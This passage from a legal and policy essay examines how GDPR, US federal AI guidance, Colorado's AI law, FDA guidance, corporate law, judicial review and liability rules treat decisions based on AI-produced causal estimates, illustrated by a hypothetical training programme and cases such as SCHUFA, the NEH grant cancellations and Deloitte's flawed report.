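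The Court held that SCHUFA made an automated decision when it produced the score, because the banks drew strongly on it. Its main reason was that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one, and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, notes that it was less clear whether a score could count as a decision than whether the other conditions applied. This doubt has some merit, because the same score would not be a decision if banks gave it little weight, so SCHUFA's legal position depends on how its customers use its scores. But if a score could not count as a decision, any organization could avoid Article 22 by buying its scores from someone else.

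The judgment does not fully settle the applicant's case, because the Court stressed that three parties were involved, whereas an agency that calculates its own scores holds all the information itself. With such an agency, a court would have to ask whether the caseworkers really decide. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that token human involvement is not enough and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

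An agency that wants to show that its caseworkers make the decisions needs a record of what they thought before they saw the score. The rate at which they agree with the score doesn't show whether it changed their decisions. Suppose caseworkers refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, a pattern that looks like the SCHUFA case. If their recorded views show that they would have refused 90 of the 100 anyway, the score changed few decisions.

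#### What the law must require of the score

Article 22 works as a prohibition that applies whether or not the applicant invokes it. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

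A public agency would normally rely on a law. In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that the safeguards in such a law must include a duty to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and to minimize the risk of errors. This is the closest thing in Article 22 to a standard for causal claims. One could argue that a score is not statistically appropriate if the estimate behind it ignores how past trainees got their places. However, the Court was considering predictions of repayment, and a score can predict well while being wrong about what training achieves.

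#### Dun & Bradstreet: what an explanation must contain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, sent her information that suggested her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the values assigned to her and a list of other people's scores for comparison.

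The Court of Justice confirmed that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. It also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot ban all access to trade secrets. A vendor that refuses to explain the agency's scores would therefore have to justify its refusal to the authority or court, not just to the applicant.

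The agency could tell the refused applicant: "You scored 2 because you worked recently. If you had been out of work for over a year, you would have scored 12 and received a place." This explanation is short and clear, and it would help him if the agency had recorded the wrong date for his last job. But it explains only how the software responds to his work history, not whether training really adds 2 points for people like him. He cannot contest that estimate without knowing how the agency compared past trainees with others. He would also struggle to discover confounding on his own, because it shows up only in data on many people.

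### The weight of the output: US federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the US government's rules for its own use of AI. This OMB memorandum, known as M-25-21, applies extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on a person's rights or safety, or on access to education, employment, government services and other programmes. An AI use can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the safeguards just by adding a reviewer.

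Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on people's rights, and the costs. A reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk receives those comments and signs. Afterwards the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, and give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. It must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Limited pilots are exempt.

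The person who signs becomes something close to a decision owner. But under the memorandum, agencies should let officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level", which could leave a junior official answering for a system that others chose. The memorandum reduces this danger by encouraging agencies to pick someone accountable for what the system is meant to achieve.

Agencies owe these duties to OMB, and the memorandum creates no rights for the public. A refused applicant could use an appeals process that the agency had set up, but could not sue the agency under the memorandum for failing to set one up.

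#### The research exclusion

M-25-21 could cover a causal claim about a programme because a decision to expand one service and close another affects people's access to both. If the director expands the programme because the estimate is above 10 points, the estimate is a principal basis for the decision.

However, the memorandum excludes AI that agencies use for basic or applied research, except research to develop AI applications for their own use. It defines applied research as original investigation into how to meet a specific practical aim. Investigating whether training gets people into work fits that definition fairly well. An agency could therefore classify the 23-point report as research and skip the safeguards.

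The exclusion is probably better read as covering the study but not a later decision that relies on it. Otherwise, a rule about the basis for decisions would not cover many of the analyses most likely to change those decisions. But the memorandum is not explicit on this point, and an official in a hurry has a reason to read the exclusion as covering both.

#### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards or stop using the affected systems. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

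Reclassification can be proper, for example when an agency labelled a system high-impact out of caution and then found that staff hardly relied on it. It can also be an easy way to comply. The memorandum provides some protection by requiring an agency to publish a summary with its reasons when it decides that a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes does not qualify. Outsiders can then compare those reasons with how staff use the system.

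### Colorado's narrower law

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in the United States. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the law covered important decisions about access to jobs, health care, education, housing and other necessities. The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

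The new law applies to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. It starts on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The change in duties is considerable:

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
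| What it regulates | High-risk AI systems | Automated tools that materially influence a decision |
| Preventing discrimination | A specific duty to do so | No such duty in this law |
| Impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| What consumers get | Protection mainly through duties on companies | Notice, an explanation after an adverse outcome, correction of data and human review |

"Materially influence" is probably an easier test to meet than "principal basis". A score that changes the outcome of a close case has influenced the decision, even if the caseworker gave more weight to an interview. A Colorado company that ran admissions to a training course would probably have to give the refused applicant an explanation, but it would not have to explain to anyone the estimate that led it to offer the course.

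Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the rewrite as a shift from broad governance to targeted disclosures and individual rights. An impact assessment covers a whole system, so a competent assessor might ask how its designers had estimated the 2 and the 12. Under the new law, each refused applicant gets an explanation of one decision, and all of these explanations could be accurate even if the estimates behind them were wrong.

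### Influence and consequence: the FDA's draft framework

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to judge causal claims about whole populations, such as whether a drug prevents heart attacks. In January 2025 it published *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The US health department still listed the guidance as a draft in July 2026. The draft is not binding, and a final version would not be either.

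The framework has seven steps. A company defines the question, then the model's context of use, meaning its exact role in answering it. The company then assesses the risk, plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role. Model risk combines model influence and decision consequence. The Digital Medicine Society summarizes influence as how much the AI output contributes relative to other evidence, and consequence as how much harm would follow from a wrong decision.

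The FDA's first example is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. An AI model predicts which patients are at low risk and can go home without 24-hour monitoring. If nothing else informs that choice, the model's influence is high and a mistake could kill someone, so the company needs strong evidence that the model works. In another example, an AI system checks how full a manufacturer's vials are. A wrong dose could be dangerous here too, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, which reduces the system's influence.

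This holds whether or not the AI output concerns an individual. RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* reports that companies already use AI tools for tasks including confounding adjustment. Adjusting for work history is one example of such adjustment. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency and the FDA agreed in January 2026 on ten principles for AI in drug development, including a risk-based approach.

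The employment agency could borrow the method:

| Use of an AI estimate | Influence | Consequence | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two advertising leaflets | High | Low | A quick check of the figures |
| Adding 1,000 places after a lottery gave a similar estimate | Moderate | High | A review of the design and code |
| Adding 1,000 places on the AI report alone | High | High | A full log, a blind re-analysis and, if possible, a lottery |

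This resembles the materiality rating in bank guidance, but it makes explicit that other evidence can lower the risk. That evidence has to be independent, so a second analysis by the same AI model would hardly count.

The method also works better for the FDA than it would for the agency. A drug company must convince a regulator that has its own statisticians and can refuse approval. The agency would be rating its own reports, and a programme manager who wanted to expand could describe the AI estimate as one consideration among many. The 10-point threshold makes that description hard to defend, because the agency had written down that the estimate would determine the decision.

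### The expansion and the refusal compared

For each of the agency's two decisions, the rules would have these effects in the places where they apply:

| Rule | Expanding the programme | Refusing one applicant |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only the general duty to support AI literacy | The high-risk duties, from December 2027 |
| GDPR Article 22 | Does not apply, because the decision is not about an individual | Applies if the score is decisive and no real human decision follows |
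| M-25-21 | Probably applies, unless the report counts as research | Applies if the score is a principal basis for the refusal |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Does not apply | Applies from January 2027 if the score materially influences the refusal |
| FDA method, by analogy | Strong evidence needed, because influence and consequence are both high | Strong evidence needed for the scoring system, since it affects 2,000 applicants |

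Other parts of the GDPR still apply to the expansion analysis because the 2,000 records it used are personal data. These provisions require, for example, a lawful basis and adequate security, but an analysis can meet both requirements and still leave out work history.

The same estimate can fall under different rules depending on how it is used. European law hardly regulates "training adds 2 points for people with recent work" when it appears only in a report to the director. Once the agency uses it to score named applicants, Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act may both apply. SCHUFA's scores similarly assigned each person to a group and assumed that the person would behave like its other members.

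Even then, most of the duties concern how the agency uses the score. The AI Act's data rules come closest to covering where the estimate came from. The provider of a high-risk system that learns from data must examine the data for bias and state its assumptions about what they measure and represent. An honest provider would have to record that caseworkers chose the past trainees, but nobody has to record this for the expansion, which depends on the same data.

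### Whether the duties should be broader

If the director adds 1,000 training places believing that training raises employment by 23 percentage points, when it raises it by 5, the agency expects 230 more people in work and gets 50. Nobody can identify the other 180, and none of them received a refusal they could appeal. A legal system that relies on individual complaints will rarely detect this kind of error, even though it may do more harm than any single wrong refusal.

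There is good reason to make organizations answer to an audit office, a regulator or a similar body for the causal claims behind large decisions. The FDA, for example, asks companies for evidence without waiting for a patient to complain. Individual rights would remain useful for correcting wrong dates and mistaken identities, which the person concerned is often the first to notice.

Cost is a serious objection to broader duties. The EU's legislators delayed the high-risk rules partly because the burden was heavier than expected. In Colorado, many technology companies worried that the 2024 law would drive businesses out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Companies have an interest in making such predictions, and nobody could test them because the law never took effect. Still, assessing every AI report would take too much staff time, as it would in a bank, so broader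 duties would have to cover only the reports behind the largest decisions.

A trigger that combines weight and consequence would pick out those reports. But organizations control how they describe their reliance on AI, so they can avoid the trigger by calling an estimate "background" or by keeping a human in the process who always agrees with it. A subject list like the EU's is harder to evade, because an organization can't easily describe admission to training as something else, but it also covers trivial uses and omits any important purpose that legislators left out. For public bodies, a spending threshold might work better than either. An agency could not easily dispute whether the cost of 1,000 new places exceeded a fixed amount, and an assessor would then examine the evidence for the decision, whether or not AI had produced it.

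Broader duties could still produce little more than paperwork. An official could fill in M-25-21's impact assessment for the 23-point report by listing the expected benefit as 23 points and the data as 2,000 complete records from the agency's own system. An independent reviewer might find nothing wrong with either entry. The assessment must cover the data's quality and fitness for purpose, but it doesn't specifically have to cover how people came to receive the treatment. Green's criticism of oversight policies applies here too, because a completed assessment may make a bad estimate look safer.

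Paperwork can sometimes help, though. If the official had to state how trainees got their places, they would have to ask a caseworker, admit that they did not know, or write something false under their own name. Any of these would give the audit office more to work with than the report alone. The agency would also have to publish the assessment, or at least send it to someone outside, because otherwise only the people who wanted the expansion might read it.

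## Liability and review by the courts

Even if no regulator examines the 23-point estimate, someone who loses money or a service because of it may go to court. Judges can overturn a public agency's decision or order a company to pay compensation. But the person must have a legal right to sue, a loss that the law covers, and proof that the estimate caused it.

### Directors who rely on an AI report

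Suppose a private training company earns $10,000 for each additional person it gets into work. Its board spends $1 million on 1,000 new places because of an AI report's estimate that training raises the chance of being in work by 23 percentage points. The board expects 230 additional people in work and a profit of $1.3 million. The true effect is 5 points, so the company gets 50 additional people into work and loses $500,000. A shareholder sues the directors.

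The company is incorporated in Delaware, as most large US companies are. Its directors owe it a duty of loyalty, which means acting in its interests, and a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide. *The Delaware Way*, the state's summary of its company law, describes the courts as deferring to directors who act loyally and carefully, an approach known as the business judgment rule. Under this rule, the shareholder cannot win by showing that the expansion was a mistake, and would normally have to show that the directors were grossly negligent in how they informed themselves.

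Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law gives directors further protection. It covers directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions, reports or statements from its officers, employees or board committees. They may also rely on "any other person" if they reasonably believe that the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence, and if someone chose that person with reasonable care. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026), an article from the University of Richmond, considers how this wording applies to AI. For the 23-point report, the candidates are:

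| Source the directors relied on | Does it fit the wording? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Probably not | Delaware's general definition of "person" covers individuals and companies, not software |
| The vendor | Possibly | It is a company, but its expertise may be in software and it never saw the analysis |
| The employee who used the AI analyst | Yes, on its face | The employee may not know how the system got 23 |
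| The company's records | Yes for the trainee records, doubtful for the report | If saving a report made it a record, the conditions on experts would mean little |
| An outside statistician who checked the analysis | Yes | The company must choose the statistician carefully |

The employee fits the section most easily, because the conditions about expertise and careful selection seem to apply only to outsiders. Read literally, the section would protect a board more when a junior employee forwards an AI report than when the vendor presents it. Courts can avoid this result by applying the requirement of good faith. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors had approved the sale of their company after a 20-minute oral presentation by a chief executive who knew little about the terms. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the section did not protect blind reliance. An employee who cannot explain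 where the 23 points came from is in much the same position as that chief executive.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI. Directors do not have to understand how a machine-learning model works internally, but their reliance on officers, experts or vendors must be informed. California's similar statute also covers only reports from specified kinds of people, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

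Directors who rely on an expert's advice can still be liable. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways to defeat a defence based on such advice. One is to show that the board missed an issue so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said. Confounding may not be obvious to directors without statistical training, but they would be much harder to excuse if a manager had warned that staff gave places to the most employable applicants.

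The section also has limits unrelated to AI. Uebler (2020) criticizes the Delaware Court of Chancery for confining its full protection to disinterested directors in duty-of-care cases, so a director who owned shares in the AI vendor might be unable to use it. For most directors, however, the section matters less than it seems, because Delaware lets a company's charter exempt them from damages for breaching the duty of care. Many companies have such a clause, so the shareholder may get nothing even if the AI report falls outside section 141(e).

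The shareholder could instead bring a *Caremark* claim, named after a 1996 case, which accuses directors of failing in bad faith to oversee the company. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, May 2026) reported that no Delaware court had yet decided such a claim about AI risk. One bad estimate would be weak evidence of bad faith, but a board's lack of any system for checking AI reports would be stronger evidence.

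Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that courts should defer to directors only where algorithms inform human judgement rather than replace it. The principle is sensible but hard to apply to causal reports, because the board always takes the final vote. A court would learn more from the minutes than from the vote, since they might record whether any director asked how past trainees got their places.

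### Agencies that must give reasons

Public agencies often have to explain their decisions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU bodies to give reasons. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but fairness or a particular statute often requires them. In the United States, courts can set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

The leading case on that test, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a causal claim. A federal safety agency had ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts. It dropped the requirement because most carmakers planned to install detachable automatic belts, and it doubted that these would get many more people to wear seat belts. The Supreme Court faulted the agency for not considering a requirement for airbags alone. It also found that the agency had overlooked inertia,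 which could increase belt use because an automatic belt stays fastened until someone detaches it, whereas people have to fasten an ordinary belt themselves.

Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts to its choice. Its action is arbitrary if, for example, it "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem" or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. If the employment agency were a US federal body, the 23-point report would be vulnerable on the first ground, particularly if a caseworker had raised work history. The test does not require the agency to be right. An agency that considered work history and gave a plausible reason for not adjusting for it might well win, because judges usually defer to agencies on technical questions.

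Judges also assess the reasons an agency gave when it acted. If the agency commissions a better analysis after someone sues, it can use the result to make a new decision but not to defend the old one.

A court might never apply this test for a job-seeker whose service was cut to fund the expansion. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had ended a clinical programme for disabled Native American children and moved the money elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that judges could not review this choice under the ordinary test, because Congress had provided a lump sum without specifying how to divide it. Many decisions about which programmes to expand also involve dividing a lump sum, so *State Farm* may not apply to them unless a statute further restricts how the agency spends the money.

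### The terminated humanities grants

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), the judgment in two lawsuits by scholars and their associations, describes how officials chose which grants to cancel. ChatGPT labelled grants and made no causal claims, but the case is one of the first to decide who is responsible when officials act on AI output.

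Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending. Fox pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He did not define DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT had to answer yes or no, with an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. It answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for a museum of ornamental metalwork.

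Fox copied the answers into the lists of grants to cancel. Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, did not know that the answers came from ChatGPT. McDonald asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then sent the cancellation notices with McDonald's name typed at the bottom as a signature, so a reviewer who relied only on the signature would have questioned McDonald instead of Fox and Cavanaugh.

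The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the labels. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. The government could not name any grant that Fox had saved after disagreeing with ChatGPT. McMahon called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument" and held that AI-generated classifications become the government's own when it adopts them in official action. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal had similarly rejected the airline's suggestion that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. The same reasoning should apply to an agency that adopts an AI analyst's estimate.

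The judgment is a weaker guide to how good the evidence behind a decision must be. McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The ruling did not rest on *State Farm*, so it does not settle how poor an AI analysis must be for a decision based on it to be arbitrary.

The *State Farm* test did help reveal the government's use of ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon held that nobody could apply the test to such a record and ordered the government to complete it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which showed that it had used ChatGPT. A challenger who suspects that an agency relied on an AI analysis may therefore gain as much from the duty to produce a full record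 as from the test itself.

Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had also used Signal, a messaging app, and some messages were lost. McMahon refused to impose a penalty, partly because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and partly because they had not proved that anyone meant to keep evidence from them. Under the US federal rule on lost electronic evidence, a judge may presume that the missing material was unfavourable only if there was such intent. An audit office can draw its own conclusions from an incomplete log without proof of intent.

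The government appealed in July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The endowment has begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

### What Deloitte's contract required

When an organization buys an analysis, its contract may give it a simpler remedy than a lawsuit over a decision based on that analysis. One example is Deloitte's 2025 review for Australia's employment department, in which the academic Christopher Rudge found invented sources. The contract was for an assurance review, which compared the IT system behind penalties for job-seekers with the law and the department's policy. Deloitte was not asked the causal question of whether those penalties get job-seekers into work.

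In public, Deloitte did not blame AI for the errors. But in a letter to the Department of Finance dated 2 September 2025, Deloitte (2025) confirmed that generative AI had produced the false citations. The employment department had agreed to one use of AI, a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. Just before publication, Deloitte's team had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff checked the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

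Besides citing invented works, Deloitte gave the wrong title for a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney and cited it in support of modular software design, although it was about conditions on social security. *Urgent response requested* (Rishniw, 2025), a set of letters and emails that the department later released, includes a journalist's questions about the article. A check that every cited work exists would not have shown that the article was about a different subject.

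Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the total price. This payment depended on a final report that met professional quality standards. Rishniw also said that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI, and she disputed Deloitte's statement that it had told the department what caused the errors. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Deloitte would pay the partial refund.

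To recover the instalment under the quality condition, the department needed to show only that the report was not good enough. Claiming damages would have been harder, because the department would have had to show that the false citations cost it money, and Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed. An agency that buys a causal analysis could also make the last payment depend on things it can check, such as a complete log of every specification and an explanation of how people came to receive the treatment.

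Deloitte's accounts of its checks also changed. The September letter described a review that had missed some errors. In an apology the following month, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Its chief risk officer had by then ordered a new review of the whole document, but the department still had to publish another corrected version in February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

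### Disclaimers, indemnities and professional negligence

A buyer of AI software usually has a weaker contract than the Australian department had. Suppose the training company pays its vendor $30,000 a year. The vendor's standard terms include a warning that output may be wrong, make the customer responsible for checking it, exclude lost profits and cap liability at one year's fees. Even if the company proved that defective software caused the $500,000 loss, it could recover at most $30,000.

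Courts do not enforce every such term. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many of the limits in a business's standard terms to be reasonable. A court is more likely to uphold a cap agreed between two companies with lawyers than one that a small charity had to accept. Some limits come from legislation instead. Schemes under Australia's professional standards laws cap the damages that clients can recover from members, and Deloitte's letters carry a notice that one of these schemes limits the firm's liability.

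An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal costs. Many AI vendors offer one against copyright claims over their systems' output, but it may not cover a wrong estimate. Some contracts also require the customer to indemnify the vendor against claims arising from the customer's use of the product. An agency that signed such a contract might have to pay the vendor's costs if job-seekers sued them both.

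In common-law countries, a consultant who sells advice must use the care and skill of a reasonably competent member of the profession. A consultant who reported 23 points without asking how trainees got their places would probably breach this duty. One who adjusted for work history and warned that motivation might also matter would probably meet it even if the answer was wrong, because the duty is to take reasonable care. Using an AI analyst does not lower the standard, since the client hired the consultant.

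The law is less settled when a vendor's software writes the report without a professional taking part. The vendor can argue that it sold a tool and gave no advice. That argument is weaker if the vendor advertised the product as a replacement for an analyst, because a customer could then more reasonably treat the output as the vendor's advice.

Disclaimers can also prevent a duty of care from arising. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency lost about £17,000 after a bank wrongly vouched for one of its clients. The House of Lords accepted that someone who gives careless information can be liable for purely financial loss, even without a contract. But the bank had given its reference "without responsibility", so the agency lost the case. An AI vendor's warning to verify all output may have the same effect, although it would protect the vendor less if customers had no way to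 see the code or the discarded analyses.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, into national law. It applies to products that go on sale after that date and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It states explicitly that software, including AI systems, is a product. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract. To help people who sue prove their case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases it can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

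None of this is likely to help with a bad estimate of a programme's effect, because the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. It also excludes pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury or damage to property. Only individuals can claim for their own harm, so the training company could not use the directive.

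If an AI system wrongly concludes that a higher dose of a drug is safe and a patient suffers kidney damage, the patient could claim medical costs and lost earnings, because these losses follow from an injury. A job-seeker who stays unemployed because of the 23-point estimate also loses earnings but has no injury, and would have to rely on national law. The directive does not treat information itself as a product, so even the patient would need to show that the AI system was defective, not just that a report contained a false statement.

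One reason for excluding economic losses from strict liability is that they can spread without limit. A published estimate might influence hundreds of agencies and investors, and liability for all their losses could exceed anything the developer earned from the product. The exclusion still leaves a considerable gap for AI-written analysis, whose errors mostly cost money. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

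### AI analysis as evidence in court

The parties to a lawsuit may also use AI. The training company could ask a new AI analyst to show that the true effect was 5 points. If a statistician presents this analysis in a US federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the company to show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Whether the rule applies is less clear if an employee with no expertise hands over the output.

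Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by requiring machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's standards if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet them. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published it in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The rule is not in force. A new rule needs the Supreme Court's approval, and Congress then has time to block it, so under the usual timetable Rule 707 could not take effect before 1 December 2027.

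One risk of the proposal is that lawyers could take it as permission to do without experts. A judge can test a statistician's reasons for adjusting for work history through cross-examination, but an AI system's fluent answer is poor evidence of why it chose a method. Rule 707 would probably not apply to the original 23-point report if the company offered it only to show what the board had read.

### Proving that the claim caused the loss

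A court that awards damages has to make a causal claim of its own. It usually asks whether the loss would have happened without the fault. In the training company's claim against its vendor, the question is what the board would have done if the report had given 5 points, which nobody can observe:

| What the board would have done with the correct estimate | Loss caused by the error |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the expansion | $500,000 |
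| Opened 500 places instead of 1,000 | $250,000 |
| Expanded anyway to please an important customer | Nothing |

The company normally cannot claim the $1.3 million profit it expected, because training with a 5-point effect could never have produced it. It might be able to if the vendor had guaranteed the estimate, but vendors rarely do.

Directors who want compensation will say they would have cancelled the expansion, but a judge has reason to doubt this. A threshold written down before the analysis is much better evidence. The company breaks even at 10 points, so minutes that made that figure a condition of expanding would support its claim, whereas a description of the expansion as a "strategic priority" in minutes from before the report arrived would help the vendor.

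Because of the standard of proof, a company in an English court recovers the full $500,000 if it shows a 60% chance that it would have cancelled, but nothing if it shows a 40% chance. The calculation changes when the outcome depended on someone else. If the company would certainly have tried to cancel but needed a customer's consent, and had a 40% chance of getting it, the court could award 40% of the loss, or $200,000, under *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995).

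Helping to cause a loss is also not always enough to make a vendor liable. If a fire destroyed $300,000 of equipment in the new classrooms, the company would have avoided that loss too by not expanding. But a vendor who supplied only the estimate would probably not have to pay for it, because the estimate was not meant to guard against fire.

The grants case avoided most of these difficulties, partly because the plaintiffs asked McMahon to undo the cancellations rather than award damages. McMahon found that officials marked a grant for cancellation once it had the DEI label, and that 1,057 grants ended on that basis alone. Yet officials put about 1,477 grants on their cancellation lists and spared only about 40. Some 420 grants therefore ended without the label, and a different answer from ChatGPT would probably have saved few of the others. This did not help the government, because its other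 reason for the cancellations, that the previous administration had awarded the grants, was also unconstitutional. If that reason had been lawful, the government could have argued much more strongly that the label changed nothing.

People affected by the employment agency's decision would have the hardest claims to prove. Suppose 1,000 job-seekers would have used the service that the agency closed, and that 500 of them would have found work with it but only 410 do without it. If the service would have harmed nobody's chances, the closure kept 90 people out of work. Each of the 590 who remain unemployed can show only a 15% chance (90 divided by 590) of being one of the 90, far below the level that a civil court normally requires. A court could therefore dismiss all 590 claims even if it accepted that the closure kept 90 people out of work. The claimants would also have to prove that the agency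 owed them a duty of care and that a correct estimate would have kept the service open.
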